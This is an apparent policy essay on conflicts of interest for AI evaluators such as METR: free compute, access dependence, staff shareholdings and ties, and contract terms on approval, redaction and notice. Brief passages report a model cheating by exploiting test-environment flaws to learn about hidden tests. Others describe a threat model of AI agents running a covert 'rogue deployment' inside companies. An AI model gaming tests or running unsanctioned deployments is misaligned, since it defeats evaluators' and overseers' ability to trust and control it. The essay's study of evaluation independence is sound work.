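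Non-public access is valuable to evaluators because of what they can learn from it. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the breadth of the analysis and the depth of access let METR put this limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. METR could not have reached the same conclusion by buying more tokens for public models.

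A developer can use an evaluator's dependence on free model access without making a threat. The evaluator knows before it starts writing that the developer can allow less time, withhold the model's raw reasoning or invite a different evaluator next time.

A developer can also offer the prospect of deeper access. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Reuters reports that Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review. SecureBio is therefore judging the work of a company that will decide how much it may see in future. There are good reasons to give a new evaluator limited access at first, and nothing suggests that Anthropic will base its decision on how favourable the review is.

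Access can also end suddenly. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI gave each other special access, with relaxed safeguards, to test each other's models. Shortly afterwards Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access in a dispute over terms of use, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. Both companies said the dispute had nothing to do with the tests. OpenAI is a competitor with plenty of other work, but a small evaluator that lost access to a major developer's models might have to abandon a line of research.

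### Evidence from stock analysts and doctors

Stock analysts are in a similar position to AI evaluators. They publish recommendations to buy or sell a company's shares, and they benefit from talking to its managers, who can choose which analysts they talk to. *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations* (Chen and Matsumoto, 2006) examines whether managers give more information to analysts who recommend buying the company's shares.

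Chen and Matsumoto could not listen to private conversations, so they looked at analysts' earnings forecasts, assuming that an analyst who gets more information from a company's managers will forecast its earnings more accurately than other analysts. They examined roughly 20,000 recommendations from September 1993 to June 2002, according to the University of Washington's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006). Analysts who issued more favourable recommendations later improved their relative accuracy more than those who issued less favourable ones.

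This correlation has other possible explanations. For example, an analyst who starts to follow a company more closely might become both more enthusiastic about it and better at forecasting its earnings. The result also concerns how companies treat analysts, and does not show that analysts changed their recommendations to keep their access, which would be the equivalent of an AI evaluator softening a report. Still, it gives some reason to expect companies to reward favourable judgments with information when they are free to do so.

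The evidence on small gifts comes from medicine. *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar, Tseng and colleagues, 2016) compared American doctors' prescriptions with the free meals they had accepted from drug companies. Doctors who had accepted a single meal promoting a drug were more likely to prescribe it over its alternatives. The odds were 1.18 times as high for rosuvastatin, a cholesterol drug, and 2.18 times as high for desvenlafaxine, an antidepressant, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Doctors who accept industry lunches prescribe more promoted drugs*. Prescribing rates were higher still among doctors who accepted more meals, or meals costing over $20.

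DeJong and colleagues warned that they had found an association, not cause and effect. Drug companies may prefer to invite doctors who already like their products. Some people argue that the meals help doctors to discuss new treatments, according to Medical Xpress' *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals associated with higher prescribing rates* (2016). If so, some of the extra prescriptions may be good medicine. England and Daud (2016) noted in *Pharmaceutical industry sponsored meals linked to increased prescribing of promoted medications* that the absolute increase in prescribing was relatively small.

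Free meals for doctors are more like free tokens for an evaluator's other work than tokens for testing the donor's model, because doctors do not need the meals to write prescriptions. If meals as cheap as $20 did influence doctors, a cap on the value of gifts would not remove the problem. The comparison is loose, though, because a doctor eats the lunch personally, often with someone selling the drug, while computing credit goes to an organisation.

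Both studies come from other professions, and there are too few AI evaluators for a similar statistical study. The analyst study is more relevant because it concerns access, which evaluators find harder to refuse than gifts.

### Remedies for free tokens

The simplest remedy is for evaluators to pay list price. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, a $600,000 grant for its computing budget, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. This suggests donors will sometimes pay for computing on this scale. But an evaluator has to raise the money, some of which then goes to the companies it is assessing, and it may run fewer or smaller tests to save money. The donor may also have its own ties to a developer.

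Paying makes most sense for the tokens an evaluator uses in its other work. In the invented example, the evaluator could avoid a $200,000 gift by spending $50,000 on a cheaper model. It would gain much less from paying to test the developer's own models, because it would still depend on the developer for access to the unreleased model.

A policy can also cap the value of free tokens. A cap on tokens for work other than testing is easy to defend, but a cap on testing could force the evaluator to stop just as it finds something worrying. It would be better to set an alert at some level of spending and have a person without ties to the developer approve anything above it. The alert would also help to catch anyone stealing tokens.

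Publishing the value is cheaper than either of these, but the evaluator still receives the gift. METR published an estimate for the Hugging Face investigation, but in its funding statement it describes its free tokens only as "significant". Epoch AI lists its paid and unpaid work with AI companies, though it may leave out engagements under $30,000. It has also committed to disclosing data access agreements with industry. A useful yearly disclosure would name each developer and give the list-price value of the tokens it provided, separating those used to test its own models from those used for other work. Compiling it takes some staff time and requires good records. An evaluator may also need a developer's consent to publish figures that would reveal how much it tested an unreleased model.

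Another option is to accept free tokens only if all the major developers offer them on the same terms. This makes an evaluator less dependent on any one company and less likely to favour the most generous. METR says it already receives tokens from several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. But one developer could block the arrangement by refusing to take part. A weaker rule would let the evaluator accept unequal offers as long as it publishes them.

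Equal terms may not produce equal access either. In 2000, US regulators introduced Regulation Fair Disclosure, which aimed to make companies disclose important information to all investors at the same time (Bilney, 2015, *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research (Digest Summary)*). *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research* (Green, Jame, Markov and colleagues, 2014) studied brokerage firms that host conferences where investors can meet a company's managers, and found that the hosts' analysts still produced more accurate and timely forecasts after the rule came in. Similarly, a developer could offer every evaluator the same number of tokens but answer one evaluator's technical questions much faster.

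### Remedies for dependence on access

An evaluator can avoid depending on developers' permission by testing only public models, as METR does for some of its work. METR labels its evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, and a later report on DeepSeek and Qwen models, "No company involvement". It labels most of its other evaluations "Partnership".

An evaluator that tests only publicly available models can warn people about a model only once they can already use it, and cannot investigate the risk of a rogue deployment inside a company. An evaluator that also tests models through access granted by developers is in a better position, because it can still publish something about a developer that stops cooperating.

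Developers' terms of service often forbid methods that an evaluator needs for testing public models. An evaluator may need to make a model produce harmful text, for example, to find out whether its safeguards work. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. They proposed two voluntary commitments by developers:

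- A legal safe harbour, under which the developer promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. These rules would usually let a researcher publish the details after 90 days at most. The developer would not have sole discretion to decide what counts as good faith.
- A technical safe harbour, under which the developer makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise the accounts of such researchers, and offers a transparent appeal if it does suspend one. The developer also promises not to limit research because it may be against the company's interests.

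Longpre and colleagues also wanted universities, nonprofits or government bodies to decide which researchers qualify. They and their colleagues had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's access programmes, but this is weak evidence of favouritism because it came from informal discussions among people who already did this research. They recognised that a developer could still defeat the purpose of outside selection by choosing only a few partner organisations and leaving out its critics.

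None of the seven developers that Longpre and colleagues reviewed had comprehensive protections for outside testing, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025). In January 2026, the security company HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour that any organisation can adopt. Organisations that adopt it commit to treating good-faith AI research as authorised and to taking no legal action against it, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*.

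A safe harbour would make it easier for evaluators to work without a developer's approval. For developers, the main difficulty would be telling researchers apart from people who want to misuse a model. For evaluators, the main limitation is that the proposal by Longpre and colleagues covers only released models, so they would still need an invitation to see an unreleased one. The proposal protects researchers from civil lawsuits but not from criminal charges, which they could face if a test makes a model generate illegal images.

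Only a legal duty to grant access would take that decision away from developers. Such a law would have to specify who chooses the evaluator and how deep the access must be. Otherwise, a developer could comply by only letting evaluators send questions to a model and read its answers. The drawbacks include a larger role for government and a greater risk that trade secrets will leak. The law would also take time, and even the yearly audits that Illinois will require do not start until 2028.

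Until then, an evaluator can ask for a written promise of access to several models over a fixed period, regardless of its findings. In an older statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that evaluators should have formal arrangements and access commitments, and that it did not yet have them itself. A developer that made such a promise would give up some flexibility, and would probably insist on exceptions for security breaches. But the evaluator could then publish a critical report without worrying about losing access to the next model.

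## Personal ties of staff and leaders

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer and pays for its own model access can still employ people who will profit if the developer does well. Many of the people who know most about testing advanced models learned it at a developer, and they may still own shares in the company and have close friends there. Strict rules on personal ties can therefore deprive an evaluator of expertise.

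A policy on personal ties can also exempt ties below a set threshold. Apollo Research's one published rule on such ties covers financial interests. METR links to a full conflict-of-interest policy from its About page, where it commits to mitigating conflicts "where possible" and disclosing any unmitigated ones in the reports concerned. Under that wording, METR need not disclose a conflict it considers mitigated, so a reader who finds no disclosure in a report can't tell whether there was no conflict or METR thought it had dealt with one.

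### Shares and options

Developers often pay staff partly in shares or options (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price), and people who leave usually keep the shares they have earned. Those shares can be worth more than several years' salary at a nonprofit.

Apollo recuses anyone "considered to have a financial interest" in an organisation from evaluating that organisation. This lets it hire people who own shares without forcing them to sell. But the published rule does not specify how large an interest must be, whether a spouse's shares count or who decides. It also covers only the organisation under evaluation, so someone with OpenAI shares could evaluate an Anthropic model, although a bad report on Anthropic might help OpenAI.

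A ban on shareholdings is simpler. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*, the published rules of an AI news outlet, forbids staff to own individual shares in companies they cover, or funds that specialise in AI, but allows broad index funds. This rule is presumably easy for a news outlet to adopt, because few reporters hold shares from a previous job at a company such as Anthropic. An evaluator with the same rule would turn away some of its best applicants, or require them to sell shares they may not be able to sell.

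Owners of shares in a private company often need its permission to sell, or have to wait for a sale that it organises. This gives a developer power over former staff who own its shares, in addition to their financial interest in its success. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had threatened in its exit documents to take back shares that departing staff had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms and said that it had never taken back anyone's shares. An evaluator should ask new staff whether they have signed such a promise, since it could stop them from putting their name to a critical report.

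Shares are easier to sell once a company lists on a stock exchange. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that Anthropic planned to list in November 2026. Existing shareholders usually must wait some months after a listing to sell. A workable rule would give staff a deadline that starts when they are first free to sell, and bar them from work on that developer until they have sold. A promise to donate the shares later is not a substitute, especially if it isn't legally binding.

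Some people try to manage the conflict themselves. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* describes its author's plan to stay financially comfortable with leaving Anthropic, and with its shares losing value, but acknowledges "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A commenter replied that anyone who will evaluate Claude's character should first make sure they won't lose huge sums if they find further training or deployment unsafe. The commenter's approach is better for a third-party evaluator, because outsiders can't check how attached someone is to their money.

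The best-known threshold comes from the US Public Health Service, which funds much of American medical research. Researchers it funds must tell their institution about financial interests that relate to their work and exceed a set limit. Interests held by a spouse or dependent children also count. For a listed company, the limit is $5,000, counting the current value of shares plus payments over the previous 12 months. For a private company, researchers must report any shareholding, as well as payments above $5,000.

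A policy writer who copies only the $5,000 figure will miss the stricter half of the rule, which would have applied to OpenAI and Anthropic while they were private. Exceeding the limit does not bar anyone from the research.

People can also stay under a threshold by counting each benefit separately. MIT (2017) prevents this by adding together everything a person receives from one entity, including pay, sponsored travel and shares. Someone with $2,000 in consulting fees, $1,500 in paid travel and $2,500 in shares would be under a $5,000 threshold on each but $1,000 over it in total.

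### Past and future jobs

Former employees know how a developer stores its records, which safeguards its staff rely on and which questions those staff would rather not answer. They may also feel loyalty or resentment toward their old colleagues, and either can distort a report.

The most common rule is a cooling-off period, during which a former employee stays out of assessments of the old employer. In METR's early days, a one-year period would have kept its founder, Beth Barnes, out of one of its first important tests. Her project tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023, less than a year after she had left the company.

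US securities regulations take a narrower approach. Someone who joins an accounting firm from one of its clients may not take part in auditing any period in which they worked for that client. The equivalent for AI would bar staff from assessing any model, safeguard or safety report they helped produce. Every evaluator should have this rule, since it adds little burden and covers the most obvious problem. A cooling-off period could then apply only to judgment calls, so a developer's former employees could still explain how its systems work.

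Future jobs are harder to regulate because the evaluator may not know about them. A researcher who hopes to join Google DeepMind, for example, has a reason to be agreeable when evaluating its models. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after Enron collapsed, bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if one of the company's top executives or finance officers worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit during the previous year. The individual can still change jobs, but the firm must give up the client, so it has a reason to care where its staff go.

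Copying this rule for AI would be a mistake while there are so few evaluators. A developer could get rid of an unwelcome evaluator for a year by hiring one of its senior staff, and the public would lose an assessment. Banning evaluators' staff from moving to a developer would probably not work either. METR is in Berkeley, and California law voids most contracts that stop people from taking another job.

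A better rule would require staff to report job talks with a developer, and stop work on that developer, as soon as the talks start. If someone leaves for a developer, a colleague should review the judgment calls they made about it in roughly their last six months. The evaluator can also publish how many of its staff have left for each developer. These measures would not detect staff who privately hope to work for a developer.

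### Spouses and close friends

A spouse's shares can usually bias someone as much as their own, which is why the Public Health Service rule includes them. Even without shares, most people would be reluctant to write a report that could lead to their spouse losing a job. The rule covers spouses and dependent children but not siblings or friends, who may matter just as much. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, has a policy that also covers gains for "other close relations". Open Philanthropy says its staff's ties give them useful context but also create conflicts.

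The publication Transformer does not let a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company cover that company directly. The reporter may write about its competitors if the article discloses the marriage. Transformer does not disclose friendships. Evaluators could adopt the rule on spouses almost unchanged, and would only have to keep the affected person off one developer's assessments.

Friendships are harder to handle, because people in this field share offices, go to the same parties and sometimes live together. Publishing every friendship would invade people's privacy, and it would tell readers very little if everyone has a friend at every developer. But ignoring friendships would miss real ties. METR disclosed that people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company staff. This is a reasonable compromise, though it would be more useful with numbers, such as "three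 of the nine authors". Staff could also tell one person inside the evaluator who their close friends at developers are, and that person could keep them from handling disputes with those friends.

Personal contacts can also help an evaluator do its job. METR wrote in the *Frontier Risk Report* that an Anthropic staff member initiated a collaboration in which METR tested the company's defences. METR hopes to arrange similar work with other companies. A policy that discouraged all informal contact might prevent such offers.

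### Side consulting and board seats

Evaluators should ban paid side work for the developers they assess. The money goes to the individual and not to the evaluator, so a ban would risk losing only the expertise of people who would rather resign than stop consulting. The ban should include speaking fees and travel. Transformer, for example, pays its own way to corporate events and refuses gifts worth more than about $50.

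Contractors need separate consideration because many rely on income from several clients. Transformer exempts freelancers from its investment rules but requires them to disclose possible conflicts to their editor, who decides whether to tell readers. An evaluator could do the same for a contractor who builds a single test, but one who helps write the findings should follow the staff rules.

Directors of a company have a legal duty to act in its interest, so an evaluator's employee who sat on a developer's board would have conflicting obligations even if the seat were unpaid. Recusal from one report would not be enough, because a director also shares responsibility for the company's plans and learns its confidential information. A developer's executive on an evaluator's board would have the same conflict and could influence the evaluator's budget and choice of chief executive. Banning both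 arrangements would do little harm, since evaluators and developers can consult each other without exchanging board seats.

Policies should be more tolerant of unpaid advisory roles. If an evaluator's employee advises a developer on its safety policy, for instance, the advice could do more good than a report. The employee should not then assess that policy, and the evaluator should publicly disclose the role.

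### How the rules affect an eight-person team

Suppose an evaluator has eight researchers, and five of them have no ties. The other three are:

- Priya, who leads the hacking tests. She left developer A two years ago and owns shares in it worth $200,000.
- Tom, the only expert on how developers monitor their AI agents. He left developer A six months ago with shares worth $3,000.
- Chloe, one of the team's two biologists. Her husband is an engineer at developer B and owns shares in it worth $50,000.

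A strict rule might bar people from working on any developer's assessment while they or their spouse own shares in any developer. A lenient rule might let people with ties work as normal if they disclose them, unless their household owns more than $5,000 of shares in the developer being assessed. Above that limit, they could build tests and explain technical points, but not score results, write conclusions or negotiate redactions.

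| Researcher | Strict rule, A or B | Lenient rule, assessing A | Lenient rule, assessing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | No part | Tests and advice only | Full part, disclosed |
| Tom | No part | Full part, disclosed | Full part, disclosed |
| Chloe | No part | Full part, disclosed | Tests and advice only |
| The other five | Full part | Full part | Full part |

The strict rule removes three of the team's eight people but a much larger share of its expertise. The team loses the head of its hacking tests, its only monitoring expert and half of its biologists. It can't always compensate by working longer, because the developer may allow only a few days for the test.

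The lenient rule keeps seven people fully at work on each assessment, but it fails in Tom's case. He left developer A most recently and may have helped build the monitoring he is now judging. His $3,000 of shares are below the threshold only because of today's valuation, and since the company is private, they could be worth far more in a few years.

A rule between these two would count any shareholding in a private company, as the Public Health Service does, and limit former employees to tests and advice for a year. Priya and Tom would then help with A's assessment without judging the results, and six people would participate fully. Only Chloe would step back from B's assessment. Someone without ties should check Priya's and Tom's scoring of B, because B competes with the company they own shares in.

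If Priya sold her shares, she could work on everything, even under the strict rule. Chloe would need her husband to sell his shares, and even then he would still work at B.

Recusal has to keep people away from information about the evaluation as well as take their names off the report. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which developer it comes from, and they refer to it by a codename. METR built this system to prevent leaks, but it could also keep a recused colleague from influencing the work informally. The system would be hard to copy in a small team that shares a room.

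Leaders need a stricter rule than staff. A chief executive who owns shares in a developer can stay out of a report on that developer, but still hires the staff who write it, sets their pay and negotiates with the developer over access. An evaluator's chief executive, and anyone else who approves its reports, should own no shares in any developer the evaluator assesses.

### The criticism of METR in September 2026

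When Dario Amodei suggested METR as an embedded evaluator, critics objected to its personal links with Anthropic and to its donors' stakes in AI companies. David Sacks, for example, criticized METR's ties to staff and investors connected with Anthropic, according to Infobae.

Infobae reports that METR's team includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Barnes worked at the last two. METR has disclosed its shared offices and the close relationships on one project. A commenter quoted by Protos pointed out that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving. This tie is more remote because it links Anthropic to a grantmaker, not directly to METR.

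METR states publicly that it takes no money from AI companies or their employees, and that it mitigates or discloses its conflicts of interest. This addresses the charge that Anthropic pays METR, but not that METR's staff are too close to Anthropic's. To address that concern, METR could publish, for each assessment, how many authors used to work at the developer, how many still own its shares and what those authors were not allowed to do.

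None of these ties shows that METR changed a finding, and METR has criticised Anthropic in public. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about the risk of catastrophe from models that automate research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. This is good evidence against METR approving whatever Anthropic writes, but weaker evidence that the ties have no effect, because nobody knows what a team without them would have written.

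NDTV reported that in November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This later finding is harder to classify as favorable or unfavorable to Anthropic, because people worried about losing control of AI may see it as a warning, while investors considering Anthropic's shares may see it as good news.

An evaluator could learn more by having two people score the same results separately, one with ties to the developer and one without. If the person with ties consistently scores more generously over several years, the ties probably matter. With teams this small, getting a clear answer would take a long time.

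### Shared outlook

Some of the suspicion about METR comes from affiliations and shared beliefs that financial disclosure forms don't cover, so it would remain even if every employee sold their shares and none had friends at Anthropic. According to Infobae, several of METR's main funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money into AI risk research. METR's mission rests on the view that humanity could lose control of advanced AI, and Amodei also warns of severe risks from AI.

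A shared outlook can affect an assessment before testing begins. Evaluators who worry most about losing control of AI will look for sabotage and deception, and may spend less time on fraud or discrimination. They may also more readily give the benefit of the doubt to a developer that talks about danger the way they do. They would not see this as favouritism, because that developer would seem more reasonable to them.

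The usual reply is that every expert has views, and someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated would be no more neutral as an evaluator. Excluding people with strong opinions about AI risk would exclude most of those who have thought about it carefully, and would let developers dismiss any critic as an ideologue.

This reply is right about recusal, but an evaluator can address a shared outlook in other ways. Transformer publishes its core views, including that AI may pose risks to society as a whole, so readers can take them into account. METR does much the same on its About page. Before a test, an evaluator can also write down what result would change its mind, and it can ask someone who disagrees with it about AI risk to review the draft. It can also publish disagreements among its staff. METR acknowledged some in its November report on Anthropic, which at least suggests that its staff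 do not all think alike.

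## Contract terms that limit what an evaluator may publish

The contract an evaluator signs to get access to a model may prevent it from reporting what it finds, even if its staff have no ties to the developer. The evaluator usually signs before anyone knows what the tests will show, so terms that seemed routine can later prevent it from telling the public about a danger.

The most extreme term bans testing altogether. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a fast-growing AI startup that offered a prominent law school a licence for a new generative AI product. The licence barred any "test or review" of the system, although the school's faculty included experts in AI governance.

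The two sides dropped the ban in last-minute negotiations, before it took effect. Ho and colleagues suggest that the school had more bargaining power than it expected, or that the clause was boilerplate from the startup's standard contract. They add that a US federal agency could not easily have accepted such a clause, because under government guidance, agencies should make sure their contracts let them test AI tools used in high-stakes settings.

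The law school was a customer. A developer that invites an evaluator has to allow testing, but it can get much the same result as a ban on testing by restricting what the evaluator may publish.

### What developers have good reason to keep secret

Developers have real secrets to protect, and an evaluator with deep access will see some of them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, set out what a developer may want to keep private and why:

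- Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train when Bucknall and colleagues wrote, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model. Theft is also a concern for national security.
- Architecture and training methods. By one estimate, better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a rival that learned a new method could save a great deal of money.
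- Training data, which can be expensive to collect and may contain personal information that privacy law protects.
- Safeguards. Someone who knows how a developer blocks dangerous requests can get around the block more easily.

Anthropic gives similar reasons for not publishing everything relevant to its safety work. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Developers also fear that evaluators working inside one company could take its proprietary information to a rival, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

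Some of the motives for secrecy that Bucknall and colleagues list don't deserve a contract's protection. A developer might hide its training data to avoid copyright claims. It might also obscure which version of a model an evaluator is testing, so that it can use one version for tests and sell another.

The best argument for confidentiality terms is that they let evaluators see more. An evaluator may need a version of the model without safeguards to measure its full capabilities, and the training data to tell whether the model reasoned its way to an answer or had seen similar problems before. A developer is unlikely to give these to someone who is free to publish them. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) also considered it valuable for developers to be able to share technical details with outsiders who will keep them confidential.

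METR's own precautions suggest that some secrecy is necessary. At METR, staff use an unreleased model's codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. New staff practise deflecting sensitive questions in mock interviews. METR also warns them about less obvious leaks:

- a calendar entry that shows up on the display outside a meeting room
- a bet on a public prediction market about something they have inside knowledge of
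- a denial that METR has access to a particular model, which lets people work out the rest by elimination

METR presumably adopted some of these rules because developers would not share information otherwise, so the rules are weaker evidence of how much secrecy is necessary.

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. If a developer trains a model on them, later results will overstate what the model can do. Bucknall and colleagues argue that current methods of external evaluation do little to protect this secrecy. A contract should therefore bar the developer from training on the evaluator's questions or keeping copies of them.

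### The Frontier Risk Report pilot as a contract

METR has described the terms of its *Frontier Risk Report* pilot in unusual detail. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Neal & Leroy (2026), a law firm, advised METR on structuring the pilot and negotiating the agreements.

The pilot went through five stages:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and provided non-public information about what they could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing.
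2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company approved the non-public information about itself that METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote a public report on the whole industry, which ran to more than 300 pages.
5. One week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft.

The companies had no right to approve the industry report, which METR called a meaningful improvement on its earlier agreements. METR presented the draft as a notice, not a request for consent. That week, it made minor edits for accuracy or to add information the companies had supplied.

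Until the companies approved the use of their non-public information, they had the right to leave without the public knowing. They could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves.

METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgment. The report states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. But METR also disclosed that the companies had removed several interesting details that supported its key claims, and that it had not flagged these in the text.

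METR acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". METR's need for good relationships with the companies affected the pilot's design, including the silent exit. It also affected judgment calls, such as which redactions to challenge and which unflattering claims to leave out. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

METR still stands by its claims and conclusions. It recommends that future assessments, by METR or anyone else, have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

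I find METR's statement credible, partly because an organisation trying to mislead people would be unlikely to publish the admissions. Leaving out claims it can't solidly defend is also good practice. But METR decided what counted as relevant while hoping to work with the same companies again, and readers can't know how many claims it left out or which companies benefited.

### Confidentiality

A confidentiality clause is reasonable as long as it defines confidential information narrowly. If the definition covers everything the evaluator learns during the work, it also covers the findings. An evaluator that discovers that an unreleased model can plan a cyberattack would then need the developer's permission to publish that finding.

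Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If confidential information is defined broadly, a clause like this has the same effect as an approval right, even if the contract never includes the word "approval".

A narrower clause would list what is secret and exclude the evaluator's own work. It could read:

> The evaluator may publish its own test results and conclusions. It will not disclose model weights, architecture, training methods, customer data, security flaws the developer has not yet fixed, or instructions that would help someone cause serious harm.

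A confidentiality clause should exclude anything that is already public or that the evaluator learned elsewhere, and each restriction should end when the reason for it does. For example, a ban on revealing that a new model exists should end when the developer releases the model.

Some test results would reveal a listed secret. For example, an evaluator might find a trick that defeats a safeguard, and publishing the trick would help attackers. The evaluator could then report that the safeguard failed, and how often, without describing the trick.

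### Approval rights

Under an approval right, the evaluator can't publish until the developer consents. Developers want this because an evaluator may not realise that a detail is sensitive, and it can't be withdrawn once public. This concern is strongest with a new evaluator. Reuters reports that Anthropic requires evaluators in the lowest of its three access tiers to get its approval before publishing.

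METR has worked under approval rights both before and after the pilot. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5. METR said at the time that no other report on its website had needed such approval. Sato, a METR employee, said METR's redactions were details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report METR had given OpenAI. According to Sato, none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

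The practice continued after the pilot. In June 2026, METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol under the same kind of approval right. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information and intellectual property, and said it had not changed any conclusions in response to OpenAI's review. But it acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

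Despite having this right, OpenAI let some unflattering findings through. METR reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. For instance, the model had exploited flaws in the test environment to learn about hidden tests. But METR judged that the model did not meet OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement, so the published report does not show how OpenAI would have treated a finding that threatened a release.

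An approval right can suppress a finding even if the developer never refuses anything. The evaluator knows who will read the draft and may leave out a claim that could start a long argument. The developer can also reply so slowly that the report comes out after the model is on sale. An informal understanding does not protect against either problem, and it might not survive a change of management.

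The solution is to write the informal understanding into the contract. The developer would get a fixed period, say five business days, to identify passages that reveal anything on the list of secrets. If it did not reply in that time, the evaluator could publish. People who know what is sensitive, such as security staff and lawyers, should review the draft. A communications team can add little to a check for trade secrets, and its job is to protect the company's image.

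If a developer insists on approving a new evaluator's work, the approval right should cover confidentiality only and expire after the first report.

### Redaction rights

A redaction right lets the developer remove specific information from a report before the rest is published. This is much better than a veto, but redactions can remove the evidence that would persuade readers of a conclusion.

Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates in its November 2026 report on the accelerating pace of AI development at Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's statement that some of the key findings that most informed its conclusions about risk "were redacted". The blogger adds that Anthropic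 removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop AI research from speeding up further.

These redactions may have been legitimate, because a rival could learn a lot from an account of what holds back Anthropic's research. But readers need the same information to judge whether the acceleration will continue. Both sides can be acting in good faith, and a better definition of trade secrets would not settle the disagreement.

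A developer can also withhold information without redacting anything. Anthropic writes its own risk reports, and METR has reviewed several of them. For a 2025 pilot report, METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts and commented publicly on Anthropic's decisions. The section on automated research in the February 2026 report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR said it had not reviewed whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. When an evaluator negotiates a right to comment on redactions, that right should therefore also cover evidence that the developer never put in the report.

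A narrower redaction clause would have four parts:

- The developer may redact only the kinds of information on the agreed list, and must give the evaluator a reason each time.
- The developer may not redact a finding because it is unfavorable.
- The evaluator may mark where each redaction is and explain how it affects the conclusions.
- If the evaluator disagrees with a redaction, it may say so publicly without revealing what is missing.

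Developers have already accepted several of these terms for evaluators working inside their companies. Anthropic's October 2026 agreement with METR allows only narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question. Apollo Research's November terms with OpenAI, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, rule out redacting a finding simply because it is unfavorable.

The second part is hard to enforce, because a developer can nearly always find another reason. An evaluator can make it more effective by proposing a substitute before accepting a deletion. For example, if the developer objects to a precise growth rate, the report could give a range. A developer that wants to protect a trade secret should often be able to accept the range, but one that wants to hide the finding will object to the range too. The contract could also name a neutral expert, bound by the same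 confidentiality rules, to read the passage and settle any remaining dispute.

### Advance notice

Developers reasonably want to see a report before it comes out so they can correct factual mistakes, spot accidental leaks and fix security flaws before attackers read about them. METR's week of notice in the pilot served these purposes without giving anyone a veto.

Advance notice of publication becomes harmful when the notice period is long or open-ended. A developer with two months' notice can publish its own more flattering account first, or release the model before anyone reads the evaluator's warning. It can also keep sending comments until the evaluator gives in to some of them, and this pressure is hard to tell from ordinary fact-checking.

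The contract should give the developer one notice period of about five to ten business days and fix the publication date in advance. It should allow an extension only for passages about a security flaw that the developer is actively fixing, and set a final deadline for publishing them. The rest of the report should come out on time.

The evaluator should also keep a record of what it changed after the developer saw the draft. METR did something similar with its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It published the original review and an updated version, each with an appendix describing the differences between them. Publishing every draft would be excessive, but a short list of substantive changes takes little effort and discourages both sides from negotiating over tone.

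### Silent exit

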